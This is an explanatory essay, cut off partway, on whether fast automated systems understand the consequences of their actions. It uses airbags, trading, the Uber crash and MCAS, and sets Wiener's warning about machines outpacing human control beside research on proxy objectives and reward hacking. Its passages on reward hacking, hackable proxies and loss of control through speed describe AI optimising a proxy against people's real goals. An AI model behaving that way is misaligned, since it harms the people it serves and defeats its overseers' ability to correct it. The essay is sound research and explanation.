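# Whether fast AI systems understand the consequences of their decisions

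## The question and the terms it needs

A fast automated system is a machine that senses, decides and acts before a person could notice and intervene. Such systems inflate airbags, trade shares, adjust aircraft in flight and run commands on computers. Engineers, philosophers and regulators have long argued over whether these machines grasp what their actions will cause, or only pursue a measurable stand-in for what people want. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about this problem in 1960.

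It hardly seems to matter whether an airbag controller understands the consequences of its decisions. Side airbags have to inflate within the first 10 to 20 milliseconds of a crash because there is so little space between a passenger and the door, as Mueller explains in *Airbags*, an overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body. Sensors measure the severity of the impact, and the controller fires the inflator if the severity is above a set threshold. The controller has no concept of a passenger or an injury, but it takes only one action, once, and engineers have already observed the result on crash-test dummies.

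The harm a machine can do depends on its speed, what its actions affect and how often it repeats them. A trading program can act thousands of times a day, and each order can change the prices that other programs respond to. Targeting software works more slowly than an airbag, but *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the US military's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran.

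US regulators estimate that frontal airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. Most were passengers, and over 90% of those passengers were children and infants, typically unbelted or in rear-facing seats that put their heads close to the bag. The sensors measured the crash but not where the child's head was. Regulators first encouraged carmakers to reduce the force of inflation, starting with 1998 models, and later required airbags that adjust when weight sensors detect a small person or a child seat. Mueller writes that serious injuries from working airbags are now rare, and regulators estimate that frontal airbags had saved 70,059 lives through 2019. The controller still has no concept of a child; people anticipated the harm and added a sensor so that the airbag would respond differently.

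### How fast is fast

*The Politics of Speed*, an April 2026 opinion article from United Nations University, describes military decisions that once took hours of deliberation as now taking "seconds, or even milliseconds". It gives no measurements, although the difference between seconds and milliseconds may determine whether a person has time to intervene.

Better figures exist for trading and airbags. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange concerning the shares of 350 large companies during nine weeks of 2015. They worked out the shortest time in which a high-frequency trader (a firm whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold positions briefly) responded to news from the exchange. Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), a paper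 on the economics and ethics of faster computing, gives the time an airbag system takes to decide, and a Clemson University guide to car electronics gives the time the bag takes to inflate.

*Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) measured how quickly 1,469 adults pressed a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen, and subtracted the delay that the monitor and mouse added. The pilot figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), on two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, and concern MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down automatically. For air strikes, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* relies on what Israeli intelligence officers told its reporters.

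| What happens | Time it takes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A trader's program responds to an exchange message (fastest observed) | 29 microseconds | Aquilina and colleagues |
| An airbag's control unit decides whether to fire | 15–30 milliseconds | Sandberg |
| An airbag inflates fully after the system detects a crash | about 50 milliseconds | Clemson University |
| A person presses a button on seeing a signal (average) | 213 milliseconds | Woods and colleagues |
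| A pilot responds to an MCAS fault, as federal guidelines assume | 4 seconds | House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure |
| A Boeing test pilot responds to the same fault in a simulator | more than 10 seconds | House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure |
| An officer approves a strike on a target that software suggested | about 20 seconds | +972 Magazine |

The longest time listed is about 700,000 times the shortest. An airbag is full before an average person could press a button, and even that comparison favors people, because the volunteers knew what was coming and had only one thing to do. Pilots first have to work out what has gone wrong, which explains the difference between the guidelines' four seconds and the test pilot's ten.

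Twenty seconds is enough time to react but leaves little time to investigate. The Israeli military describes the process differently, stating that a trained analyst must identify each target and an authorised officer must approve it. Both accounts can be true, because the rules cover who decides and the officers' figure is how long they took. A system that waits for approval is not strictly a fast automated system, but it begins to behave like one when the approval becomes a formality.

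A language-model agent is a large language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or placing orders. It has no fixed place on this scale, because each step lasts as long as the model takes to write its output and the tool takes to finish, which may be a second or many minutes. Its supervisor, the person whose job is to watch the system and correct or stop it, often has trouble with the number of steps, since the agent can take many while the supervisor is still reading about one.

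Speed is not inherently harmful. Sandberg points out that a fast enough controller keeps a system stable where a slower one would oversteer, like a novice steering a boat. Japan's earthquake warning network stops trains before the shaking reaches them. He identifies two problems: a "cybernetic" gap, where a process moves too fast for people's means of controlling it, and an "ethical" gap, where it moves too fast for the human world that has to set its goals.

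### Four meanings of "understanding consequences"

People who ask whether a machine understands consequences may be asking about quite different abilities, and a machine can have some without the others.

The least demanding is reacting to a signal. The airbag controller does this, and so does much very fast trading. Aquilina and colleagues studied "latency arbitrage", in which a price changes in one place and programs race to trade against offers elsewhere that nobody has yet updated. The opportunity is so obvious that the programs compete mainly on speed. Reacting without checking can be hazardous. Sandberg recounts that oil prices jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur war of forty years earlier, and that double-checking would have been too slow.

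A more capable system predicts effects on its proxy objective, the measurable quantity that its makers built or trained it to pursue in place of what people want. For example, a program that sells a large block of shares may estimate how far its own orders will push the price down, and spread them out to get a good average price. It does predict consequences, and usefully, but only those that affect its score. Military software has proxies too. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that commanders use targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Those systems do not assess whether more strikes bring victory.

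A system might also predict effects outside its proxy objective. The selling program, for example, might forecast what its orders will do to other investors or to the stability of the market, which became a pressing concern in the Flash Crash of May 2010. Downstream effects like these are results of an action that come later or fall outside what the system measures. They can be large even when each action is trivial. The average race in the London data was worth about £2, and a program can win one without knowing how such races affect other investors. Yet Aquilina and colleagues estimate that market rules that eliminated these races would cut investors' cost of liquidity, roughly what they pay to trade promptly, by 17%.

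In the most demanding sense, a system understands the consequences of its decisions only if it weighs them as people would. A selling program could accurately forecast a market panic and sell anyway, because its objective includes no penalty for causing one. People disagree about how to weigh harms, so this standard is unclear in some cases, but nearly everyone would accept some needless braking to spare a pedestrian's life.

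### A harm predicted and ignored

In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then relabelled her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, and it kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's way.

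The Uber car's software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began, and she had spent most of the last six seconds looking down toward the centre console. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision still required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed, and Uber had not programmed the car to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe. The system sounded an alarm and started a plan for a gradual slowdown.

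The car predicted only that two paths would overlap. It never classified her as a pedestrian, so it is fair to object that it had no notion of a death. But a correct label at 1.2 seconds would not have lifted the emergency rule, which depended on how hard the car would have to brake. Engineers had weighed the nuisance of false alarms against the value of late, hard braking long before. After the crash, the company changed the rule so that the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

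A consequence model, which researchers often call a "world model", is whatever in a system lets it predict what its actions will cause. The car's consequence model was the software that projected other objects' paths and compared them with the car's, but it didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Look-ahead means using a consequence model to compare possible actions before taking one. The car did this too. It planned a route around the unknown object 1.5 seconds before impact, but a new prediction ruled the route out 0.3 seconds later. Look-ahead can also happen at design time, when engineers test a machine's actions in advance and build what they learn into the design, as they eventually did for airbags and children.

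Latency is the delay between an event and the response to it, and computing accounts for only part of that delay. Woods and colleagues estimate that people take about 131 milliseconds to detect a signal and spend the rest of their response time moving a finger. Looking ahead takes time, which adds to latency. Uber's one-second pause, which was partly meant for checking, used up five-sixths of the time that remained. Acting sooner also has a drawback because, as Sandberg notes, an early decision rests on less information.

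### Fixed code and learned models

A fast automated system may run on fixed code, whose rules programmers wrote, or on a learned model, whose behaviour comes from training on examples or training to raise a score. Many systems combine the two.

MCAS was fixed code, and NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) sets out its rule. With the autopilot off and the flaps up, MCAS lowered the nose whenever a sensor's reading of the wing's angle to the oncoming air exceeded a threshold. If the pilots corrected this with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS lowered the nose again after five seconds. Anyone who reads that rule can work out that if a sensor is stuck on a high reading, MCAS will keep lowering the nose after the pilots correct it.

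Nobody can read a large learned model in that way. Its makers test it on a sample of situations and infer how it will behave in others. It may contain a consequence model that no one put there on purpose, or it may lack one and still pass the tests. Training can also produce reward hacking, where the model scores well on the proxy objective in a way its designers did not want. Fixed code can also follow a bad proxy, but it doesn't search for new ways to score well on it unless someone has programmed it to.

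Evidence about hand-written software applies only partly to trained models, and vice versa. Findings about the people who work with the machine transfer best, because a pilot who needs ten seconds to respond will need that long with either kind of software. Failure rates and remedies transfer badly. An engineer can correct a faulty threshold and check the correction line by line, whereas retraining a model may change its behaviour in situations that nobody was trying to fix.

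### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical theorems apply most widely. A proof that every system of a certain kind will neglect whatever its objective omits covers even systems that nobody has built yet, provided they meet its assumptions. A real trading program may not meet them, because it may not maximise anything consistently or may face limits that the mathematics leaves out. Researchers have to check this by observing the program.

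Experiments let researchers change one thing and observe the effect, but they usually put nobody at risk and leave out some real conditions. The volunteers who pressed buttons for Woods and colleagues lost nothing by being slow. Even simple reaction times are hard to measure consistently. Averages in recent large studies range from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds, and the researchers suspect that delays in computer equipment explain part of the spread. More seriously, Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS reproduced the movement of the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controlled, but not the shaking control column or the airspeed and altitude warnings that the faulty sensor activating MCAS would also set off. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses in the two crashes and an earlier flight with the same fault differed from one another and did not match what Boeing had assumed.

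Accident reports describe events with real stakes, unlike experiments, and often give a timeline to the tenth of a second. They are the best source on how a particular failure unfolded, but a poor guide to how often failures happen, because they are written only after a failure. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and nobody wrote a comparable report on the uneventful trips. Those trips are also limited evidence of safety, because on an 11.2-mile loop they total only about 560,000 miles, while American drivers as a whole cover tens of millions of miles for each road death. One death in 560,000 miles is alarming, but a single death is not enough to establish a rate.

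Large records can show what fast systems did, provided they capture the right events. Ordinary stock exchange data list successful trades and cancellations but omit attempts that came too late, so researchers using them could identify the winner of a race to trade but not the losers. Aquilina and colleagues included the failed messages and counted about 537 races a day in the average FTSE 100 share, accounting for about 22% of trading volume. The messages show who tried to trade, when and at what price, but not what a program had predicted when it sent an order, or whether it had predicted anything. Claims about cause and benefit also require a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The figure of 70,059 lives saved by airbags is an estimate that relies on such a comparison, since nobody can count the people who would have died without them.

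## Norbert Wiener's argument about fast machines and its critics

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines. He warned about fast machines in a December 1959 lecture, which the journal *Science* published in May 1960. His main example of a machine that learned was an IBM program that played checkers. The program gave numerical weights to features of the board, such as how freely the pieces could move, and adjusted them to best match the games won. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

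Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used such programs to attack the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in. He accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but thought they might do so too late. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act much faster than people.
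2. People may therefore understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished.
3. Stopping a machine in time takes information that something is going wrong, as well as a switch.
4. A machine pursues the purpose its makers gave it, even where this differs from what they want.
5. So if a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for people to step in, they must make sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really desire.

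Wiener explained the need for information with a medical comparison. People with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles, but they cannot stand because they cannot sense what position their bodies are in. He made the same point to people who said that we can always turn a machine off, writing in the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* (quoted in Goodreads' *Cybernetics Quotes*) that we first have to know that the danger point has come.

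Wiener's example of a wrong purpose is a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The factory makes so many unsaleable bottles that the owner may go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. This can happen even if the machinery isn't especially fast. The owner had months to switch it off and lacked only the sales figures. People need to find out about the harm and be able to act on it before it becomes irreversible, and speed makes this harder by giving them less time.

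The war machine is a harder case. Wiener expected that militaries might use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They would have to train such a machine on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars for it to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins the game but would destroy the country. Better sales figures would have saved the bottle maker, but nobody can collect equivalent data on nuclear war in advance.

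The argument has a gap, however, because people who can't interrupt a machine's action may still be able to correct the machine before it acts again, so its purpose doesn't always have to be right the first time. Nobody can interrupt an airbag, yet engineers and regulators made airbags much safer by correcting them between crashes, though children died before they did so. Wiener's conclusion is therefore strongest where one failure would be intolerable, or where a machine acts so many times before anyone reviews the results that there is effectively no chance to correct it in between.

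### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose own checkers program had beaten him, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," Samuel wrote. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are those its programmer specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also specified.

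Even if all of this is true, the bottle maker would still go bankrupt. The factory has no will and carries out its owner's instruction exactly. The owner never thought about bottles being made after the warehouse was full, but this follows from maximising productivity, so it is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense. Samuel showed where a machine's behaviour comes from, but this does not address Wiener's concern, which was whether the programmer would foresee the behaviour or notice it in time.

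Samuel's point does count against another part of Wiener's article, which compares machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters. It also rightly blames people rather than machines. In drafts of a review of an earlier Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) still complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings" and described Wiener's later fears as largely unjustified. Yet he endorsed Wiener's 1952 view that the dangers of the machine are those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", which is all that the argument about fast machines requires.

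The two men differed mainly over timing. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported that Samuel told the business magazine *Fortune* his program won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Samuel also expected people's control over machines to grow as they understood them better. Wiener could have accepted both statements. But a player who needs years to check an analysis cannot use the result during the game, and Samuel did not explain how people would reach that understanding sooner.

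Samuel's reply is also more reassuring about fixed code than about learned models, whose rules no programmer writes. His program was an early step toward such models, since it set its own weights.

### Moor on which decisions to delegate

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, argued that a computer's competence at a given kind of decision is an empirical matter, so people should settle such disputes by testing machines. He thought a long record was enough evidence where decisions are clearly right or wrong, as in betting on horses, but that the reasons given for each decision matter more where even experts disagree. He cited MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

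Moor rejected the rule that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. He imagined computers that drive cars with far fewer deaths than human drivers, with accidents soaring whenever people take over. In that case, he argued, it would be better to stop people from taking over. Wiener wrote in *God and Golem, Inc.* (preface dated 1963) that he would hate to ride in the first trial of an automatic car without a handle for taking control. The two positions are compatible, because Wiener had a first trial in mind, while Moor assumed a car with an established safety record.

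A war machine cannot acquire such a record from real wars. Moor knew that computers already took part in decisions about launching missiles, and he considered false claims about their competence especially dangerous in such decisions. He also warned that economic pressure would discourage people from asking for evidence that a machine was competent.

He would ban computers only from choosing our basic goals and values or the priorities among them. This sounds like Wiener's conclusion, but the rule is harder to follow than it seems. The bottle maker never asked a computer to choose any values, but he gave debt no weight when he told the factory to maximise output and didn't mention debt. Any proxy objective sets priorities through what it leaves out, a problem that later researchers have studied mathematically.

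### Gaps in speed, and slow information

In discussing the "cybernetic" gap, Sandberg distinguished several ways to lose control of a system. The people in charge may be unable to follow the system's state or to work out a response quickly enough, which was Wiener's worry. Every part may also work well on its own while the whole system behaves badly, or the parts may fail to coordinate. A faster supervisor might help with the first problem but not with the others if nobody is watching the whole system.

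Faster computing does not always produce faster decisions. A system has to wait until it is certain enough that the condition it is looking for has occurred, and Sandberg expects the slow arrival of information to limit speed more than computation does. Signals already travel at close to the speed of light, and a sensor that takes more samples per second collects less light or sound in each, so noise obscures more of the signal. In practice, the maximum speed of a decision depends on how much uncertainty people will accept.

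This limit applies to the machine as well as its supervisor. A bottle factory with an infinitely fast computer would still have to wait to find out whether customers bought the bottles. When effects take months to appear, the machine's speed gives it no advantage over people, except that it can do much more in the meantime.

Physical distance also limits how long leaders have to decide. Sandberg notes that a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, roughly enough for a telephone call between leaders, but only five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. Better computers would not lengthen the flight, although faster warning might leave more of that time for deliberation.

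Sandberg calls the steadying effect of a fast enough controller a "cybernetic feedback shift". The shift can also happen in reverse. If the process speeds up but the controller does not, a controller that worked well can suddenly become worse than having no controller.

### A worked example of delay

A simple equation shows how this happens. Let x(t) be the error at step t, meaning how far a machine has drifted from where its supervisor wants it. At each step the supervisor corrects the error by a fraction k of its measured size, using data that are d steps old:

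x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

The error settles to zero only if k lies between 0 and 2 sin(π/(4d+2)), with the angle in radians. At the upper limit, the error keeps swinging back and forth without shrinking.

| Age of the data in steps (d) | k must stay below | Length of one full swing at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 steps |
| 1 | 1 | 6 steps |
| 2 | 0.62 | 10 steps |
| 10 | 0.15 | 42 steps |
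| 100 | 0.016 | 402 steps |

The limit comes from trying solutions of the form x(t) = z^t, where z may be complex. Substitution gives z^(d+1) − z^d + k = 0, and errors die away if every root z has magnitude below 1. All the roots do when k is slightly above zero, and as k increases, the first ones reach magnitude 1 at k = 2 sin(π/(4d+2)). *PipeMare* (2019), a paper on training neural networks with delayed corrections, proves that roots that cross this boundary never return, so errors don't die away for any larger k.

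Suppose the supervisor chooses k = 0.5 and the error has been 1 for some time. With current data, the error halves at every step. With data ten steps old, the supervisor keeps subtracting 0.5 for eleven steps, because the data still show an error of 1. By then the true error is −4.5. The supervisor eventually sees this and corrects in the other direction, again for too long, and the error reaches almost 19 at step 29. Each correction was sensible given the data, but doing nothing would have been better, since the error would have stayed at 1.

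Suppose the supervisor's information is always one second old. If the machine takes one step per second, d is 1 and the supervisor can use any k below 1. At ten steps per second, d is 10 and the limit on k falls to about 0.15. The supervisor is as quick as before, but the old way of correcting the machine now makes it unstable.

The supervisor can still remove error as fast as before by making smaller corrections, since ten corrections of 0.15 remove about as much error in a second as one of 1.5. But the faster machine takes ten times as many actions while it is off course. The speed-up therefore matters most when each action adds harm, as it may when a trading program sends orders.

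The equation also assumes that an uncorrected error stays the same size. Some errors grow instead, and these are harder to control. If an uncorrected error grows by a fraction g at each step, no fixed k can control it once g reaches 1/d. When the data is ten steps old, that limit is 10% growth per step.

Supervisors can avoid such a crude rule by making one correction and waiting until its effect shows up in the data before making another. In *DREAM*, Gürbüzbalaban, Rafı and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of delay in programs that search for the lowest point of a mathematical function. If the delay is d steps, a program that waits makes one update every d+1 steps. They cite a proof by Arjevani, Shamir and Srebro that, in the worst case, no method of the usual kind can avoid a slowdown of roughly that size. Their own method corrects at every step and stays stable by extrapolating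 from the direction in which it has recently been moving. A human supervisor could also anticipate where the machine is heading, but would need a good consequence model of the machine, and Wiener's concern was that people would lack one. Waiting requires less understanding, but the machine continues to act in the meantime unless someone can pause it.

### Does speed alone bring loss of control?

*Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a 2024 wiki page from the research group AI Impacts, extends the worry to civilisation as a whole. The argument is that if AI makes events move too fast for people to choose among outcomes, the future will probably be bad by human standards. The page also lists counterarguments, some of which apply only to civilisation as a whole. One is that deliberate steering may have little to do with whether civilisations survive. Another is that predicting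 something as rare as human extinction requires strong evidence.

Another objection on the list, which applies to any fast machine, is that AI will also speed up the detection of danger and the response to it. Sandberg agrees that if the controller and the process speed up together, nothing changes. This is a good answer for dangers people already understand. Wiener considered failsafe devices legitimate and useful against those, but of very little value against a danger nobody has recognised. Sandberg points out that trading halts have this weakness, because they stop the events their designers described but may let others through.

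AI Impacts also objects that the argument would justify worrying about many technologies and may not identify the dangerous ones. Speed alone is a poor guide to danger. Airbags deploy too fast for anyone to intervene and have saved tens of thousands of lives, whereas Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner over six months. Wiener wrote that similar problems arise whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

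David Johnson and Arthur Kobler warned that military computers would react so fast that the people nominally making the judgments would have no time to make them. Burck replied that such warnings came from supposition rather than experience, and that a business which surrendered its judgment to a machine would lose to smarter competitors. Whether it would lose depends on what the competition rewards. Sandberg describes contests in which being first matters more than being good, which pushes firms to neglect safety. A firm that paused to check its program's decisions would lose such a contest even if its judgment were better.

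The most practical objection is that people can control something without matching its speed. Sandberg observes that societies already work in layers, with slow-changing constitutions beneath laws, policies and fashions that change faster. Supervisors can likewise set a machine's limits in advance and review its results later, and governments can impose delays where speed benefits no one. But each layer has to understand the one it governs. Sandberg suggests that oversight may have failed in this way before the financial crisis, when regulators did not understand the new financial instruments they were supposed to oversee.

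## Mathematical results on proxy objectives and on models of consequences

How seriously to take Wiener's warning depends on how much harm a slightly wrong purpose can do. Researchers have since worked out mathematically when a machine with a roughly right objective will do roughly the right thing and when it won't. They have also proved theorems about what a machine must know about the world to pursue an objective well.

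### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a reliable statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

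In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus some random error, so the options with the highest scores tend to owe part of their score to error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose true quality and error both follow bell curves centred on zero, with the same spread. An option that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 2, which is half its score but still above average.

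In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, an instrument that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit will mislead anyone who uses it to predict storm damage. The causal variant occurs when acting on a measure breaks its connection to the goal. A builder who relies on a model of wind speeds may put up so many windmills that they change the wind, and a program that predicts share prices from past trades may not account for the effect of its own orders. The adversarial variant involves other people with different aims. According to a popular story, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward.

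In *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, one critic called the adversarial category too broad to be very useful and doubted that Goodhart had the regressional one in mind. Regressional error seems milder, since it usually makes a good choice look better than it is, whereas the other variants can turn a good choice into a bad one.

Even plain error can do harm if very large errors are common enough. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the outcome depends on how often the gap between proxy and goal is extreme, which is called the tail of the gap. When the tail is long, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and optimizing the proxy further may not help the goal or may even set it back. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the same question without assuming that the goal and the error are independent.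 Speed matters because a machine that compares millions of options is much more likely to find the extreme errors than a person who compares ten.

### Values that the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied objectives that omit something people value. Their model makes these assumptions:

- People care about L attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each one.
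- Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.
- The machine's proxy rises with J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and doesn't depend on the rest.
- The machine keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because until then the machine can still lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

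The main theorem shows that the machine will eventually push people's utility down to any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if the states that are both possible and at least that good form a bounded set. Boundedness roughly means that going too far in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or terrible. Given some technical conditions, steadily diminishing returns are enough to ensure this, because each further unit the machine moves does less good where it goes and more harm where it came from.

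Without diminishing returns, the omission can be harmless. If a unit of one attribute always requires the same resources and adds the same value as a unit of any other, the machine can shift resources between attributes without changing the total value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrated the theorem with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.07 each and leaves the others at 0, for a utility of about 14.1. When the researchers simulated this system, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Whichever two attributes they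 put in the proxy, utility eventually fell below its starting level.

### A worked example

Suppose a program runs a railway line and divides ten units of track time between running trains (throughput, s) and leaving gaps between them (safety margin, m). The true value is √s + √m, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The program's makers reward it only for √s, and it starts at s = 2.

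| Throughput s | Margin m | Proxy √s | True value √s + √m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Up to s = 5, the proxy and the true value rise together, so anyone who tested the program in this range would conclude that the proxy works. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls. The first unit past the peak lowers the true value by 0.02, and the last by 0.84. The loss is limited because the margin cannot fall below zero. The theorem's unlimited losses require an attribute that can fall much further.

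Suppose the program moves r units per second from margin to throughput, and its supervisor needs ten seconds after the peak to notice the decline and change the objective. By then s has reached 5 + 10r, up to a maximum of 10.

| Speed r (units per second) | Time from s = 2 to the peak | s when the supervisor acts | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 seconds | 6 | 4.45 |
| 0.3 | 10 seconds | 8 | 4.24 |
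| 0.4 | 7.5 seconds | 9 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 3 seconds | 10 | 3.16 |

The objective and the supervisor are the same in every row. The outcome depends on the program's speed multiplied by the supervisor's delay. If the product is below 3 units, the railway ends up better than it started, and if it is 5 or more, the whole margin is gone. The slowest program keeps nearly all the possible gain, even though its objective is as wrong as the others'.

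Ten seconds may be optimistic, because the decline is gentle at first. A supervisor who can't detect a drop smaller than 0.1 wouldn't notice the decline until s had passed 7. The supervisor can move the units back afterwards but can't undo a collision that happens in the meantime.

### Correcting the objective in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this result. In their model, people observe the world at regular intervals and either switch the machine off or give it a new objective. They found that a machine that can be wasteful might destroy an enormous amount of something valuable for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. They therefore assumed an efficient machine, which reduces the attributes omitted from the proxy only as far as doing so helps raise the proxy.

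With an efficient machine, a partial objective can be safe for small changes. People should choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource used. Any small rise in the proxy then raises true utility too. On the railway, the sensitivity of throughput is 1/(2√s) and that of the margin is 1/(2√m). At s = 2 these are 0.35 and 0.18, so people should reward throughput. The sensitivities are equal at s = 5, and beyond that point people should reward the margin instead.

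People can repeat this and improve the world each time, provided the machine doesn't change it too much between reviews. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this condition as a limit on how quickly the machine changes the world relative to how quickly people react. Their result formalizes Wiener's concern and shows that the objective doesn't always have to be complete at the start. But the model assumes that the people in charge can see every attribute and know how much they value each one, which the owner of Wiener's bottle factory could not.

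A second approach is to forbid the machine from changing any attribute that its objective doesn't mention. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, however fast the machine works. But on the railway this would prevent any improvement, since all ten units are in use and throughput can grow only if the margin shrinks. It is also hard to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. In theory, combining the two approaches works best. If people repeatedly reward the most and least sensitive attributes while freezing the others, the world converges on the best possible state.

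### When a proxy cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe no matter how hard a machine optimises it. They compared policies, which are complete rules for choosing actions. A proxy is hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true objective, and unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

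Suppose a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because no set of rooms that scores higher than another is worth less. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be hackable. Rewarding each room equally is unhackable if the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen but is worth only 2.5.

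These examples assume that the robot never randomises. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a machine can choose its actions with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true objective does, except in trivial cases where the proxy or the true objective gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's expected score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Two such sums can agree on every comparison across a continuous range of policies only if they are essentially the same.

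The railway example shows how strict this is. Suppose engineers limit the program to s = 2, s = 3.3 or s = 5. If the program must pick a single value, a higher proxy always means a higher true value. But choosing between 2 and 5 by coin toss gives an average proxy of 1.825 and an average true value of 4.357, while always choosing 3.3 gives a lower proxy (1.817) and a higher true value (4.405). The proxy is therefore hackable, although both policies improve on the starting true value of 4.24.

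Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, in which hacking occurs only if optimising a reasonable proxy leaves people worse off than some existing policy did. By this definition, the railway program has hacked its proxy at s = 10 but not at s = 7, even though s = 7 is already past the peak. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a proof that a proxy corrected with feedback can be optimised without hacking in this looser sense.

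Skalse and colleagues proved that for any machine limited to a finite list of policies, there is a useful unhackable proxy that is not just a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result slightly by excluding lists whose policies all differ along a single line. Engineers who write fixed code can sometimes use the result, because they can restrict what the machine may do until the proxy is safe. This is harder with a learned model that assigns adjustable probabilities to many actions. Experiments are needed to find out how often hackable proxies lead to real hacking.

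### What a robust agent has to know

The results so far apply whether or not the machine can predict the effects of its actions. Some researchers have argued that capable machines may not need this ability. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently by sensing and reacting, without any internal representation of its surroundings.

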